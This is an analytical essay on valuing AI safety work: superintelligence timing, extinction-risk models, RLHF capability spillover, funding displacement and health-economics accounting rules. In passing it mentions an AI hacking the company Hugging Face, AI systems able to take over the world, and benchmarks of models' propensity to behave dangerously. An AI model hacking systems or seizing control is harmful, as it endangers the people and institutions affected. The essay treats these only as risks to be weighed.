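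Bostrom's own *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took the impersonal view and came to nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. Faster technology brings a good future forward by a few years, while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, and one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth in expectation. Removing that point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, compared with about 15 months if we count only deaths among people alive today.

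Barnett rejects applying the 2003 argument to AI, partly because AI systems that killed humanity would survive it. They might build a civilisation and spread through space, so the loss would be limited to the eight billion people alive at the time. This fully answers the argument only if the AI future would be worth as much as the human one. If the AI future were worth half as much, removing one percentage point of risk would still justify a delay of five million years. Barnett reasonably warns against assuming that computers can't be conscious, but a conscious successor could still lead a miserable life or want nothing that people would recognise as worthwhile.

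Barnett's other objection is that nobody can predict effects over billions of years, and that a delay matters to the distant future only if it changes things permanently. The same doubt applies to long-run benefits. If forecasts are useless beyond 50 years, an analyst has to leave out most of the 1,400-year lives, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 42%. An analyst who counts those centuries needs a reason to leave out the people born during them. Bostrom's calculation includes the 900th year of someone alive today but nothing for a child born next year, who could expect to live just as long.

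Moderate concern for future people can lengthen the best delay. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. People alive today could still expect to live about 1,008 years, compared with 1,120. The delay grows this much because life expectancy hardly changes for years on either side of the date that maximizes it, so each extra year of safety research reduces it only slightly.

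Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found a similar gap between private and shared interests. A risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. The developers and leaders who choose the launch date are among those who would gain the extra centuries.

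## Should averting one catastrophe earn less credit because others may follow?

A world that avoids an AI catastrophe may suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic a century later, just as a patient who survives a heart attack may later need care for dementia. People will reach the billion-year future in *Astronomical Waste* only if they also survive every later danger.

### The same risk every century

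Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, proposed a simple way to allow for later dangers, which David Thorstad developed further in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that each century people survive is worth v, that each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

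v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r) ÷ r

Now suppose an intervention removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survivors get this century, worth v, and then a future worth v(1 − r) ÷ r, which together come to v ÷ r. The intervention therefore adds

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk r cancels out. The table shows why, for an intervention that halves this century's risk.

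| | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 4v | 99v |
| Increase in the chance of surviving this century | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of surviving this century | 5v | 100v |
| Value of the intervention | 0.5v | 0.5v |

Halving a 20% risk prevents extinction 20 times as often as halving a 1% risk, but the future it saves is worth only a twentieth as much, so both reductions add the same value. Even eliminating this century's risk adds only v, which Ord calls "large, but not overwhelming."

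The cancellation depends on measuring the reduction as a fraction of the existing risk. Removing one percentage point adds 0.05v when the risk is 20% and v when it is 1%. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, defends using fractions because a percentage point is probably much harder to remove when the risk is already low. This is plausible in general, but a particular safety measure may not follow the pattern.

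The cancellation also depends on every century having the same value. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 0.5v if the risk is 20% per century, but 5v if it is 2%. In both variations, a higher risk in every century makes prevention less valuable.

### AI as one danger among several

AI safety work removes only part of the total risk, so other dangers affect its value even in the simple model. Suppose AI poses a 5% risk of extinction every century. Eliminating that risk for this century adds v if there are no other dangers, but only a quarter of v if other dangers bring the total risk to 20%.

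Other dangers in the same century also reduce the benefit of averting one catastrophe, but this matters less. If AI and everything else each carry a 10% risk, eliminating the AI risk raises the chance of surviving the century from 81% to 90%, a gain of nine percentage points instead of ten. The philosopher Adam Elga agrees that the difference is modest for risks below 10%.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows how much later dangers can change a cost-effectiveness estimate. In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that without such a catastrophe, 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years. One of their three methods of estimating the risk gave a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. Thorstad kept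 that method but added other extinction risks.

| Total risk per century | Cost per life-year if the cut lasts forever | Cost per life-year if it lasts one century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 20% | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad estimates that good global health charities save a life-year for about $100. Biosecurity is more cost-effective than these charities in the original estimate but less cost-effective in three of the four cells. Its benefits still mostly exceed its costs, because many governments value a life-year at tens of thousands of dollars. Counting later dangers is therefore more likely to move biosecurity below global health in the ranking than to make its costs exceed its benefits.

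The top-left figures match the original ones by coincidence. At a risk of 1% per century, civilisation lasts about 100 centuries on average, and a permanent cut in risk helps in each of them. The total is the same as in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation, where a cut lasting one century protects 10,000 centuries.

Later dangers don't affect every ranking. If two programmes only lower the risk of extinction this century, the analyst multiplies both reductions by the same v ÷ r, so their order doesn't change. The size of v ÷ r matters when one programme lowers extinction risk and the other does something else, such as preventing malaria, or when one of them also changes later risks.

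### One danger removed once, or every danger lowered for good

Suppose AI accounts for half of this century's risk. An AI safety programme could eliminate that half for this century only. For the same money, governments could set up an international body that lowers every extinction risk by 5% in every century. A permanent cut of a fraction f reduces the risk from r to (1 − f)r, which adds

[f ÷ (1 − f)] × (v ÷ r)

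At a total risk of 20% a century, the AI programme adds 0.5v and the international body adds 0.26v. At 1%, the AI programme still adds 0.5v, but the international body adds 5.3v. The two add equal value at a risk of about 10.5%. The international body's permanent cut in risk does better when total risk is low because there are more centuries in which it can help.

The time horizon can reverse this ranking too. With a risk of 1%, an analyst who counts fewer than 20 centuries will put the AI programme first, because the international body's benefit builds up slowly. Even a cut-off of 20 centuries is only just long enough to put the international body first.

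The comparison therefore depends heavily on how long the international body lasts. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán calls the duration of an effect its persistence. A law restricting computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. At a risk of 1%, the international body would have to keep lowering risk for more than 1,000 years to match the AI programme. Hardly any institution has lasted that long, so the formula for a permanent cut gives the body far too much credit unless its work makes people safer after it has gone.

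### If the danger is temporary

Many people who think the present risk is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that begins when a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself and ends when it learns to control that power. If this is right, preventing extinction now is worth much more than in the simple model.

Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% a century after that. The safe period is worth 999v to anyone who reaches it. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by two points, and survivors have an 80% chance of getting through the next one. The gain is about

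0.02 × 0.8 × 999v = 16v

With a constant 20% risk, the same intervention adds 0.1v. If only this century is dangerous, prevention is also more valuable when the risk is higher. Doubling this century's risk doubles the value of removing a tenth of it.

The gain shrinks if the danger lasts longer or the later risk is higher. *High risk, low reward* gives these figures, again assuming that a tenth of this century's risk is averted and that the risk is 20% during the dangerous period.

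| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

A time of perils also changes the ranking of the AI programme and the international body. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, the AI programme adds about 80v, while the international body adds 51v even if it lasts forever. The AI programme ranks first because most of the danger comes early and the programme removes much more of this century's risk.

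### Reasons to expect safety, and reasons to doubt it

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad objected that an earlier version of their model attributed the danger to consumption, whereas AI and engineered pathogens are dangerous because of technology. The newer version answers that objection by letting technology raise the hazard directly, but it still relies on governments choosing good policies. Thorstad doubts they will, since each country pays for its own safety measures while most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

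Other arguments for a safe future are weaker. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how that would make extinction hundreds of times less likely. Thorstad considers all countries uniting. China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so uniting would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but a hostile AI could probably follow them to Mars. Ord also puts all natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 for the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for total existential risk.

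Thorstad leaves aside the argument most relevant to AI safety, that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils. Bostrom has suggested that a single powerful agent might manage the remaining dangers. If so, preventing an AI catastrophe would also lower later risks, and it would be wrong to value the centuries gained as if today's level of danger persisted. But AI could also help people invent new weapons faster than it helps them develop defenses. An analyst who assumes that safe AI removes other risks should explain how and include the chance that it adds some.

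Sittler describes two pictures of extinction risk. If most of the risk comes from a few causes, such as war and pandemics, then a civilisation that has survived for 1,000 centuries has probably dealt with them. If it comes from an endless supply of new technologies, surviving the old ones gives little protection from the next. Even a limited supply could be deadly, since the chance of surviving 500 new technologies that each carry a 1% risk is below 1%. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* therefore considers several dangerous periods, which it calls great filters. Each additional period with a 50% chance of survival halves the expected value of everything after it.

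### A small chance of a very long future

Even a small chance of a time of perils can dominate the calculation. One commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* suggests that a stable, advanced civilisation might face a risk of about one in a million per century. If risk falls to that level after two dangerous centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk adds about 16,000v. If this future has only a 1% chance, the intervention is still worth about 160v, 1,600 times its value with a constant 20% risk. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* therefore objects that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that risk will never become very low.

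A similar complaint applies to models that do let the risk fall. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* points out that if the risk is 0.01% a year after the dangerous period, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10⁻⁴³. That practically rules out a long-lived civilisation, which is a strong assumption to make by default.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give surviving for a billion years either a very high or a very low probability. Sittler answers that this means surviving ten million centuries in a row, which has only about a 0.005% chance even if the risk is one in a million per century. This weakens the case for expecting a billion years, but a future of 10,000 safe centuries would still outweigh most present concerns.

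Few people may be alive in those centuries. Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears that, if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A very low later risk would then add little value, because most of those births would happen within a few centuries. Thorstad thinks a permanent decline is quite likely. But demographers have no track record of predicting births over thousands of years, and the projection leaves out digital minds.

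The calculations so far also assume that a world saved from extinction is as safe afterwards as any other surviving world. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that prevention may mostly delay extinction slightly. This is a reasonable worry if the same weakness causes several dangers. A world that only just avoids an AI catastrophe may have careless governments that also handle pandemics badly. If such worlds face a later risk of 40% a century instead of 20%, surviving this century is worth 2.5v instead of 5v, so prevention earns half the credit. But the post goes too far in treating the chance of a long future as almost unchanged. If the AI danger is a single event largely unrelated to later ones, a world saved from it should have about the same prospects as any other surviving world.

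### Whether the gained time is good

So far v has been positive. Sittler calculates the value of each future period as the chance of reaching it, multiplied by the number of beings alive then and the average value of their lives. That average could be negative, for example under a permanent dictatorship or in a civilisation that creates huge numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. Preventing extinction would then do harm, and a low risk of extinction later would increase the harm by making the bad future last longer.

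Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 70% chance of a good future, worth 1 per century, and a 30% chance of a bad one. If the bad future is worth −2 per century, the expected value is 0.1 per century, a tenth of what it would be if the good future were certain. If the bad future is worth −3, the expected value is −0.2. The expected value becomes negative when the bad future is worth less than about −2.3, and people with different views about suffering could easily disagree about whether it is that bad.

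*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a report from a 'red-teaming' exercise, concludes that extinction may be the lesser evil given how bad the future could be. The team began with little background in the subject, and the conclusion rests on a possible future without an estimate of how likely it is. The report also argues that humans plausibly benefit animals overall by reducing the number of wild animals. That argument depends on most wild animals having lives not worth living, which nobody has established.

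Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, lists historical trends that give some reason for optimism (longer lives, fewer child deaths and wider moral concern), but doubts that anyone can project them over thousands of years. Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of expert political forecasts fell towards chance after about five years. Kruus considers it plausible that people know nothing about whether the far future will be good or bad. In that case, its possible benefits and harms cancel out, and Kruus finds reducing extinction risk less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

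We have some reason to think that people will try to avoid misery, even if we can't predict an election ten years away, so the evidence doesn't justify claiming complete ignorance about the far future. Even a slight lean towards a good or bad future also changes the result. If a good future has a 51% chance and an equally bad one 49%, the 16v gain from the time-of-perils example falls to 0.32v, which is still three times the gain with constant risk. If the percentages are reversed, it becomes a loss of 0.32v. Nobody can judge the far future precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so a ranking that depends on the difference is unreliable. Prevention still benefits people alive now and their children, and Shulman and Thornley's calculation shows that these benefits alone can justify a good deal of it.

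Doubt about whether the future would have positive value should also change which interventions look best. In the example with a bad future worth −2, raising the chance of a good future from 70% to 71% increases the expected value from 0.10 to 0.13, or by 30%. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases it by only about 1%. Safety work that prevents a permanent dictatorship, or teaches AI systems to care about suffering, may therefore rank above work that only prevents extinction. A bad century is still not by itself a reason to give up on later ones, because survivors can sometimes fix a bad society, whereas extinction is permanent. This argument is weaker if the same AI that keeps people alive also prevents them from changing their society.

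### Counting later dangers once

An analyst can account for later catastrophes either by lowering the chance of survival or by subtracting a separate expected loss. Suppose preventing an AI catastrophe gains one further century worth v, with a 20% chance that a pandemic destroys all of that value. The analyst can multiply v by 80% or subtract an expected loss of 0.2v, and either method gives 0.8v. Using both gives 0.6v, because it counts the same pandemic twice against the AI programme. Also adding an allowance for catastrophe to the discount rate would count it a third time.

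Some later burdens should be counted separately from the risk of extinction. A pandemic that kills a million people lowers the value of a century but not the chance of reaching the next one. Guarding against later dangers can also lower a century's value. Sittler notes that halving the risk might require people to give up new technologies or accept much stronger surveillance. An analyst who expects such measures to bring the later risk down to 0.1% should subtract the lost value. If the measures use up a tenth of the value of every safe century, the 16v gain falls to about 14.4v.

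## Should safety research be charged for faster AI progress and fewer warning signs?

In most of the calculations so far, safety research could only lower the risk of catastrophe. But the way companies and governments react to the research could raise it. AI companies can use the results to build products that sell better, or let outside funders pay for work that the companies would have funded themselves. If the research prevents embarrassing failures, governments may see less reason to act. An analyst has to decide whether to count these effects against the research.

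### Safety methods that make AI easier to sell

Capability spillover is the part of safety research that also makes AI systems more powerful or easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argues that researchers need to try simple solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that more ambitious safety methods use many of the same parts as RLHF.

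Critics think RLHF made chatbots good enough to sell and so attracted money for capability research. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, had about 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. One critic, commenting on Christiano's post, estimated that ChatGPT did as much for capability research as $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT impressed people because it was easy to talk to and they hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to lack RLHF, and called it commercially unviable. This would be good evidence against Christiano's view, but the claim that Bing lacked RLHF relies on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft trained it.

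The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than they first seemed. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The critic thought the $10 billion would speed up AI three to five times as much as the same amount of average AI spending, which would turn one to two weeks into three to ten weeks. Christiano's "wild" guess for the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models was a few days.

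Spillover speeds AI up where a pause delays it, so Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much risk a lost week adds. Losing a week at the start of takeoff would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points if the total risk is 75%, and by about 0.1 points if it is 5%. Safety research that brings AI forward by a week has to remove more risk than that to be worthwhile. Earlier AI could also save lives, and an analyst who counts deaths during the delay against a pause should credit spillover with preventing some. A week of ordinary deaths is equivalent to at most 0.015 points of extinction risk, so this credit offsets only a small part of the added risk.

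Christiano thinks losing a week in 2018 matters little, because few people were then working to reduce the risk. This is right if safety work grows along with AI progress. But if it grows over time regardless of AI progress, the week lost is the last one before powerful AI arrives, when far more people are working on safety.

He also argues that holding back RLHF would only have postponed progress, which would then have been more sudden once people realised how capable AI had become. This resembles the build-up of unused computing power during a pause. A commenter objected that people could respond to the surprise by deciding not to rush. So the amount of delay that would have lasted depends on how people would have reacted.

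### What safety tests show about spillover

Researchers have better data on how safety scores relate to general capability than on how much safety research speeds up AI progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

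Later studies found weaker links between safety and general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same kind of capability ranked models consistently, but tests of the same kind of safety did not, possibly because a single safety label covers several different things. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict.

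The choice of models can also produce a false pattern. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared a test of whether agents avoid harmful tasks with a test of whether models recognise harmless behaviour as harmless. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 among 18 models.

These correlations show whether more capable models are safer. They don't measure spillover, which depends on whether a safety method leads to more capable models sooner. A method could improve a safety score that has no link with capability and still help a company attract customers. Christiano thinks RLHF speeds up AI this way, by making it more useful rather than by adding dangerous abilities. A high correlation is better evidence that the safety score would probably have risen anyway as developers built better models, which is a different problem.

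### Work that companies would have done anyway

A commenter told Christiano that his work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner does make a difference, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. Both answers are right, but the first applies to benefits as well as harms. If others would have developed RLHF a year later, Christiano's work added at most a year of research into its flaws and brought sales forward by at most a year. An analyst who discounts the harm because others would soon have done the work has to discount the benefits too.

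Today's funders face the same question. AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for safety research, since they want to avoid lawsuits, regulation and damage to their brands. In a simple economic model, a company spends on safety until an extra dollar would earn just as much in capability research. If a charity then pays for safety work the company had planned, the company can cancel its own project and spend the money on capability research instead.

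Let x be the share of a grant that only replaces company spending. Let B be the benefit of one more dollar of safety research and h the harm from one more dollar of capability research. Each dollar of the grant is then worth

(1 − x) × B − x × h

Suppose h is a tenth of B. If half the grant replaces company spending, each dollar is worth 0.45B, and the grant does net harm only if more than 91% of it replaces company spending. But its rank can change at a much smaller share. When half is replaced, the grant already ranks below research that no company would pay for and that achieves only 0.5B per dollar.

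Similarly, if a charity buys a drug that the NHS was about to buy, the NHS spends the money it saves on other patients, so the donation still improves health. Replacement is more worrying in AI because the company may spend its savings on something that adds to the danger.

The simple model probably overstates the problem for some research. Companies have strong reasons to fix failures that customers notice, but weaker reasons to study dangers that would appear only in much more capable systems. Researchers who care about catastrophe may also do a planned project better than the company would have, for example by fixing the cause of a failure instead of hiding it. A published method might also make further safety work more productive, which could lead a company to spend more on that work.

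Rethink Priorities leaves these reactions out of its current model because there is little data on what other funders would have done. It notes that a grant can attract new funders as well as displace existing ones. It expects displacement to be a smaller problem in small fields, where fewer funders are likely to step in. An analyst who can't estimate x can still calculate how high it would have to be to change the ranking.

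### When fewer incidents mean less caution

An argument from September 2026 extends this reasoning to governments and the public. Visible failures worry people, who then put more effort into safety. That effort reduces failures, so the worry fades and the effort falls again. For example, companies had stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety after an AI hacked the company Hugging Face. If outside researchers prevent such incidents, companies and governments may do less themselves.

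This reaction weakens the benefit of the research but doesn't reverse it. Suppose the research would prevent g incidents a year if nobody reacted, and each incident that does happen prompts enough effort to prevent k others. Once everyone has adjusted, the research prevents

g ÷ (1 + k)

Half of the original benefit remains if k is 1, and a fifth if k is 4. The research becomes nearly useless only if people react very strongly to each incident.

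The claim that preventing incidents does harm also depends on early incidents being useful. Until AI systems are able to take over the world, people can survive AI failures and learn from them, and a shocking failure might persuade governments to agree on a treaty. After that, a failure may itself be the catastrophe. Preventing early incidents could therefore deprive people of a chance to protect themselves later.

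Suppose an incident would kill 1,000 people and has a 1% chance of prompting rules that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, the expected benefit is 80,000 lives saved, far more than the 1,000 lost. But governments might respond badly, for example by rushing to build military AI before their rivals do, and nobody has good evidence for how likely either response is. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a response that raises the risk by 0.2 points, the expected benefit disappears, leaving only the 1,000 deaths.

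Covid-19 was a much larger warning about pandemics than any AI incident has been about AI. Yet even the case for the warning-sign argument includes the suggestion that countries would be better prepared for pandemics today if well-funded campaigners had been ready before Covid-19. If so, a disaster may not be enough to produce good policy. Small early incidents can also prompt safety work that prevents larger, more persuasive ones, so doing less safety research might not produce the expected warning.

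Christiano answered an earlier version of this objection, which held that RLHF hides problems and gives people a false sense of security. He replied that without RLHF, developers would have hidden most of the same problems with cruder fixes, and that RLHF makes it easier for researchers to create realistic examples of failure. Such examples can warn people without hurting anyone, though a real disaster would probably get more attention. The objection also hardly applies to research on problems that current systems don't have yet, because that research prevents few incidents now.

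### What a chance of harm does to the estimate

All three channels mean that safety work might raise the risk. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, separates the chance that a project has any effect from the chance that the effect is good. Let e be the chance of any effect, and a the chance that an effect is good. Let R be the reduction in risk if the project helps, and d the size of a harmful effect as a fraction of R. The expected reduction is

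e × R × [a − (1 − a) × d]

Rethink Priorities used this approach in 2023 to compare hypothetical projects that each cost $100 million, counting benefits over the next 120 to 180 years. The four projects below each have a 90% chance of having some effect, and any harmful effect is 10% to 60% as large as the beneficial effect would have been. The first and third columns are in hundredths of a percentage point per $1 billion.

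| Risk removed if the project helps | Chance that an effect is harmful | Expected risk removed | Healthy life-years gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10% | 3.2 | 374 |
| 1 to 10 | 45% | 1.5 | 200 |
| 0.5 to 5 | 10% | 1.6 | 188 |
| 0.5 to 5 | 45% | 0.8 | 88 |

Raising the chance of harm from 10% to 45% cuts the expected risk reduction by about half. If we take 35% as the typical size of a harmful effect, only about a quarter of that loss comes from the project doing harm, and the rest comes from it helping less often. All four projects still do better than buying malaria nets, which gains about 19 healthy life-years per $1,000 in the same comparison.

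A small chance of harm makes the expected value negative only if the harm would be much larger than the benefit. If the harm is 35% as large as the benefit, which is a typical size, the chance of harm would have to exceed 74%. If harm and benefit are equally large, it would have to exceed 50%. A 10% chance is enough only if the harm is more than nine times as large as the benefit.

Even so, a chance of harm can change a ranking. The second and third projects in the table are nearly tied, because the second could achieve twice as much but is more likely to backfire. A donor who is even slightly averse to making things worse, or to making no difference, should rank the third project first. Rethink Priorities found that every project with a 45% chance of harm scores below zero under even slight aversion of this kind, while projects with a 10% chance can stay above zero under slight to moderate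 aversion.

These inputs are illustrations, not measurements of AI safety work. A separate 2023 Rethink Priorities model assumes by default that AI projects have a "nontrivial" chance of raising the risk, but a staff member told users to put "very little trust" in the default settings. With a long time horizon, even 150,000 simulations are too few to show reliably whether a project's expected value is positive, because the average depends mostly on a few rare simulations in which the project prevents or causes extinction.

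### Whose decision is it?

The analyst should count the likely effects of a company using safety research to sell a better chatbot, even if the company deserves all the blame for them. Researchers don't decide to race, and the company makes its own choice to use their work. Some health economists similarly defend leaving out a survivor's later care because it is a separate choice, but that defence works only if people would be willing to refuse the care. A company probably won't refuse to use a profitable method, even though it could.

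The benefits of safety research also depend on other people's choices, since a safety method lowers risk only if developers use it. If an analyst left out a company's decision to sell products because it was a separate choice, they would also have to leave out the company's decision to make those products safer. Most safety research would then appear to achieve nothing.

A longer chain of decisions is harder to predict. Clatterbuck warns that the effects of actions are especially uncertain when they depend on how people react to one another. In the argument about warning signs, fewer incidents reduce public worry, less worry leads to weaker rules, and weaker rules raise the risk. Suppose an analyst has a 90% chance of being right about the direction of each step. If mistakes are independent and any two cancel out, the chance of being right about the overall direction is 76%. At 70% per step,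 it is only 53%. A useful safety method affects sales in fewer steps, so an analyst has more reason to charge research for that effect than for the loss of a treaty that governments might have signed after an accident.

A funder may also have moral reasons to treat faster AI progress and fewer warning signs differently. A funder who pays for a useful safety method accepts that companies may profit from it, whereas one who withholds the money so that an accident will alarm the government is relying on people getting hurt. That is a reason not to withhold it, even if the funder's forecast is right.

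## Which accounting rules carry over from health economics, and what do they do to a ranking?

A funder choosing between safety research and a delay has to weigh side effects such as faster AI sales and another year of ordinary deaths. Health economists and government analysts have long dealt with such effects, and six of their rules also work for AI safety, though each has a limit.

### Which effects to count

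One rule that carries over is to count both the costs and the benefits of gained time. *Economic evaluation of health promotion for older people* gives consistency as the general reason. Counting both doesn't always add a net cost. The last year of life is the most expensive, but it usually costs less when people die older, so a treatment that postpones death can lower medical spending. Delaying AI also has both costs and benefits, since researchers learn more but people keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured. The rule is limited because some effects have no common unit. Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the value of lost AI services separately, so readers have to weigh them for themselves.

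An effect should be included if the intervention causes it, whether or not the two share a topic. Turner and colleagues define related medical costs by disease, so curing hepatitis C gets credit for a liver transplant the patient no longer needs. But sorting by disease can leave out almost all the costs. For a 65-year-old Dutch man with heart failure, Mokri and colleagues report that related care costs only about 0.2% as much as unrelated care. In AI safety, sorting by topic would leave out cancer deaths during a pause, because cancer is not an AI risk. It would also count AI accidents against the pause even if they would have happened anyway.

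Analysts can't trace every consequence. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guide to comparing policy options, advises them to focus on the costs and benefits most likely to decide between the options. They can ignore an effect too small to close the gap between those options.

One rule that carries over is to name the perspective of an analysis and list what it leaves out. HM Treasury counts value to UK residents, so under its rules a global catastrophe counts only for the victims who live in the UK. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states that it takes a person-affecting perspective and that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. The Second Panel's impact inventory is a table for recording the same kind of information. But a list of omissions doesn't show how large they are. For a benefit that has no price, HM Treasury suggests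 calculating how much it would have to be worth for the proposal to break even, then judging from past evidence whether it is likely to be worth that much.

### Where to stop, and how to add up

In health economics, the time horizon should extend until the options no longer differ. *Targeted versus universal prevention*, a study of programmes against cardiovascular disease, compared horizons of 25 years, 50 years and a lifetime. The shorter horizons left out some of the costs and some of the health gains. HM Treasury wants analysts to cover a proposal's whole life, but its standard horizon is 60 years for infrastructure and only 10 for regulations. It allows longer horizons by agreement for projects such as vaccination programmes and nuclear waste storage. A legal pause on AI would be a regulation, so its standard horizon would be 10 years, and its main effects could easily come later.

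A ranking can depend on what happens after the danger has passed, which an analyst might not have counted. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether an AI company should take extra computing power for safety from its customers or from research that makes its models more capable. Taking it from capability research delays the end of takeoff, so customers wait longer for the best models and for the computing power that capability research will no longer need. In the main scenario, customers lose less for the same safety gain if the computing power comes from capability research, provided they will get less than 63.5% of all computing power after takeoff. Above that share, they lose less if it comes from them directly. Customers start with 45% and could end up with 95%, so the ranking depends on their share after takeoff.

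Gan also points out a mistake that a longer horizon can lead to. If a model assumes that customers get less service after takeoff than during a slowdown, postponing the end of takeoff seems to help them. The model then credits safety research with a gain that comes only from that assumption.

Extinction is the hardest case for the rule that an analysis should run until the options stop differing, because a future with people always differs from one without them. The analyst has to stop where forecasts become worthless, state that this is the reason for the cutoff, and check whether later effects could change the ranking.

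One rule that carries over is to count each risk only once. The 1.5% discount rate for life and health in HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance already includes one percentage point for catastrophic risk, so an analyst who uses it shouldn't also subtract the expected deaths from a background catastrophe. Bostrom avoids similar double counting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by modelling the chance of death directly and leaving it out of the discount rate. Overlaps can be hard to find. A war over AI, for example, could belong to either the transition risk or the background risk, so an analyst might count it in both, or leave it out of each on the assumption that the other covers it.

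Report switching values. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows how, using an imaginary project called Option Willow. Its benefits have a present value of £3,540,000, and its costs other than the initial investment come to £958,000. The net value is therefore zero when the initial investment is

£3,540,000 − £958,000 = £2,582,000

The planned investment is £2,000,000, so it could rise by 29% before the project stopped being worthwhile. HM Treasury also suggests calculating the value at which another option would overtake the preferred one. A switching value doesn't show how likely the input is to reach it. The calculation also normally varies one input at a time, so it can miss two errors that are harmless separately but reverse a ranking together.

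### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Health economists have tables of average spending at each age, but nobody has a similar table for a month of delay to AI. An analyst has to guess how many cures the delay postpones, how likely a pandemic or nuclear war is during it, and how fast AI development goes afterwards. Medical estimates also need many assumptions, but they start from records of people who have lived through those ages.

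AI safety also has no single fixed budget from which to work out a threshold, because companies, charities and governments fund it separately. A legal pause uses little of that money, since most of the losses it causes fall on customers, investors and patients.

There is no agreed price for reducing extinction risk either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer. Even with very low estimates of the risk, like those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. Almost any measure that works at all would pass a threshold that high, so it is little help to a government deciding how much to spend.

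Medical mistakes are also easier to correct. A health service can withdraw a drug that disappoints, although some patients will have suffered, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone at once and leave nobody to learn from it. Expected values don't reflect this difference, because a 1% chance that 8 billion people die counts the same as 80 million certain deaths. HM Treasury warns that confidence intervals often fail to capture rare, extreme outcomes. For decisions that are hard to reverse, it suggests real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open. Nobody can undo a disastrous launch, but people who delay can still launch later, provided the delay eventually ends. However, the method usually requires a probability for each scenario, which can make the results look more precise than they are.

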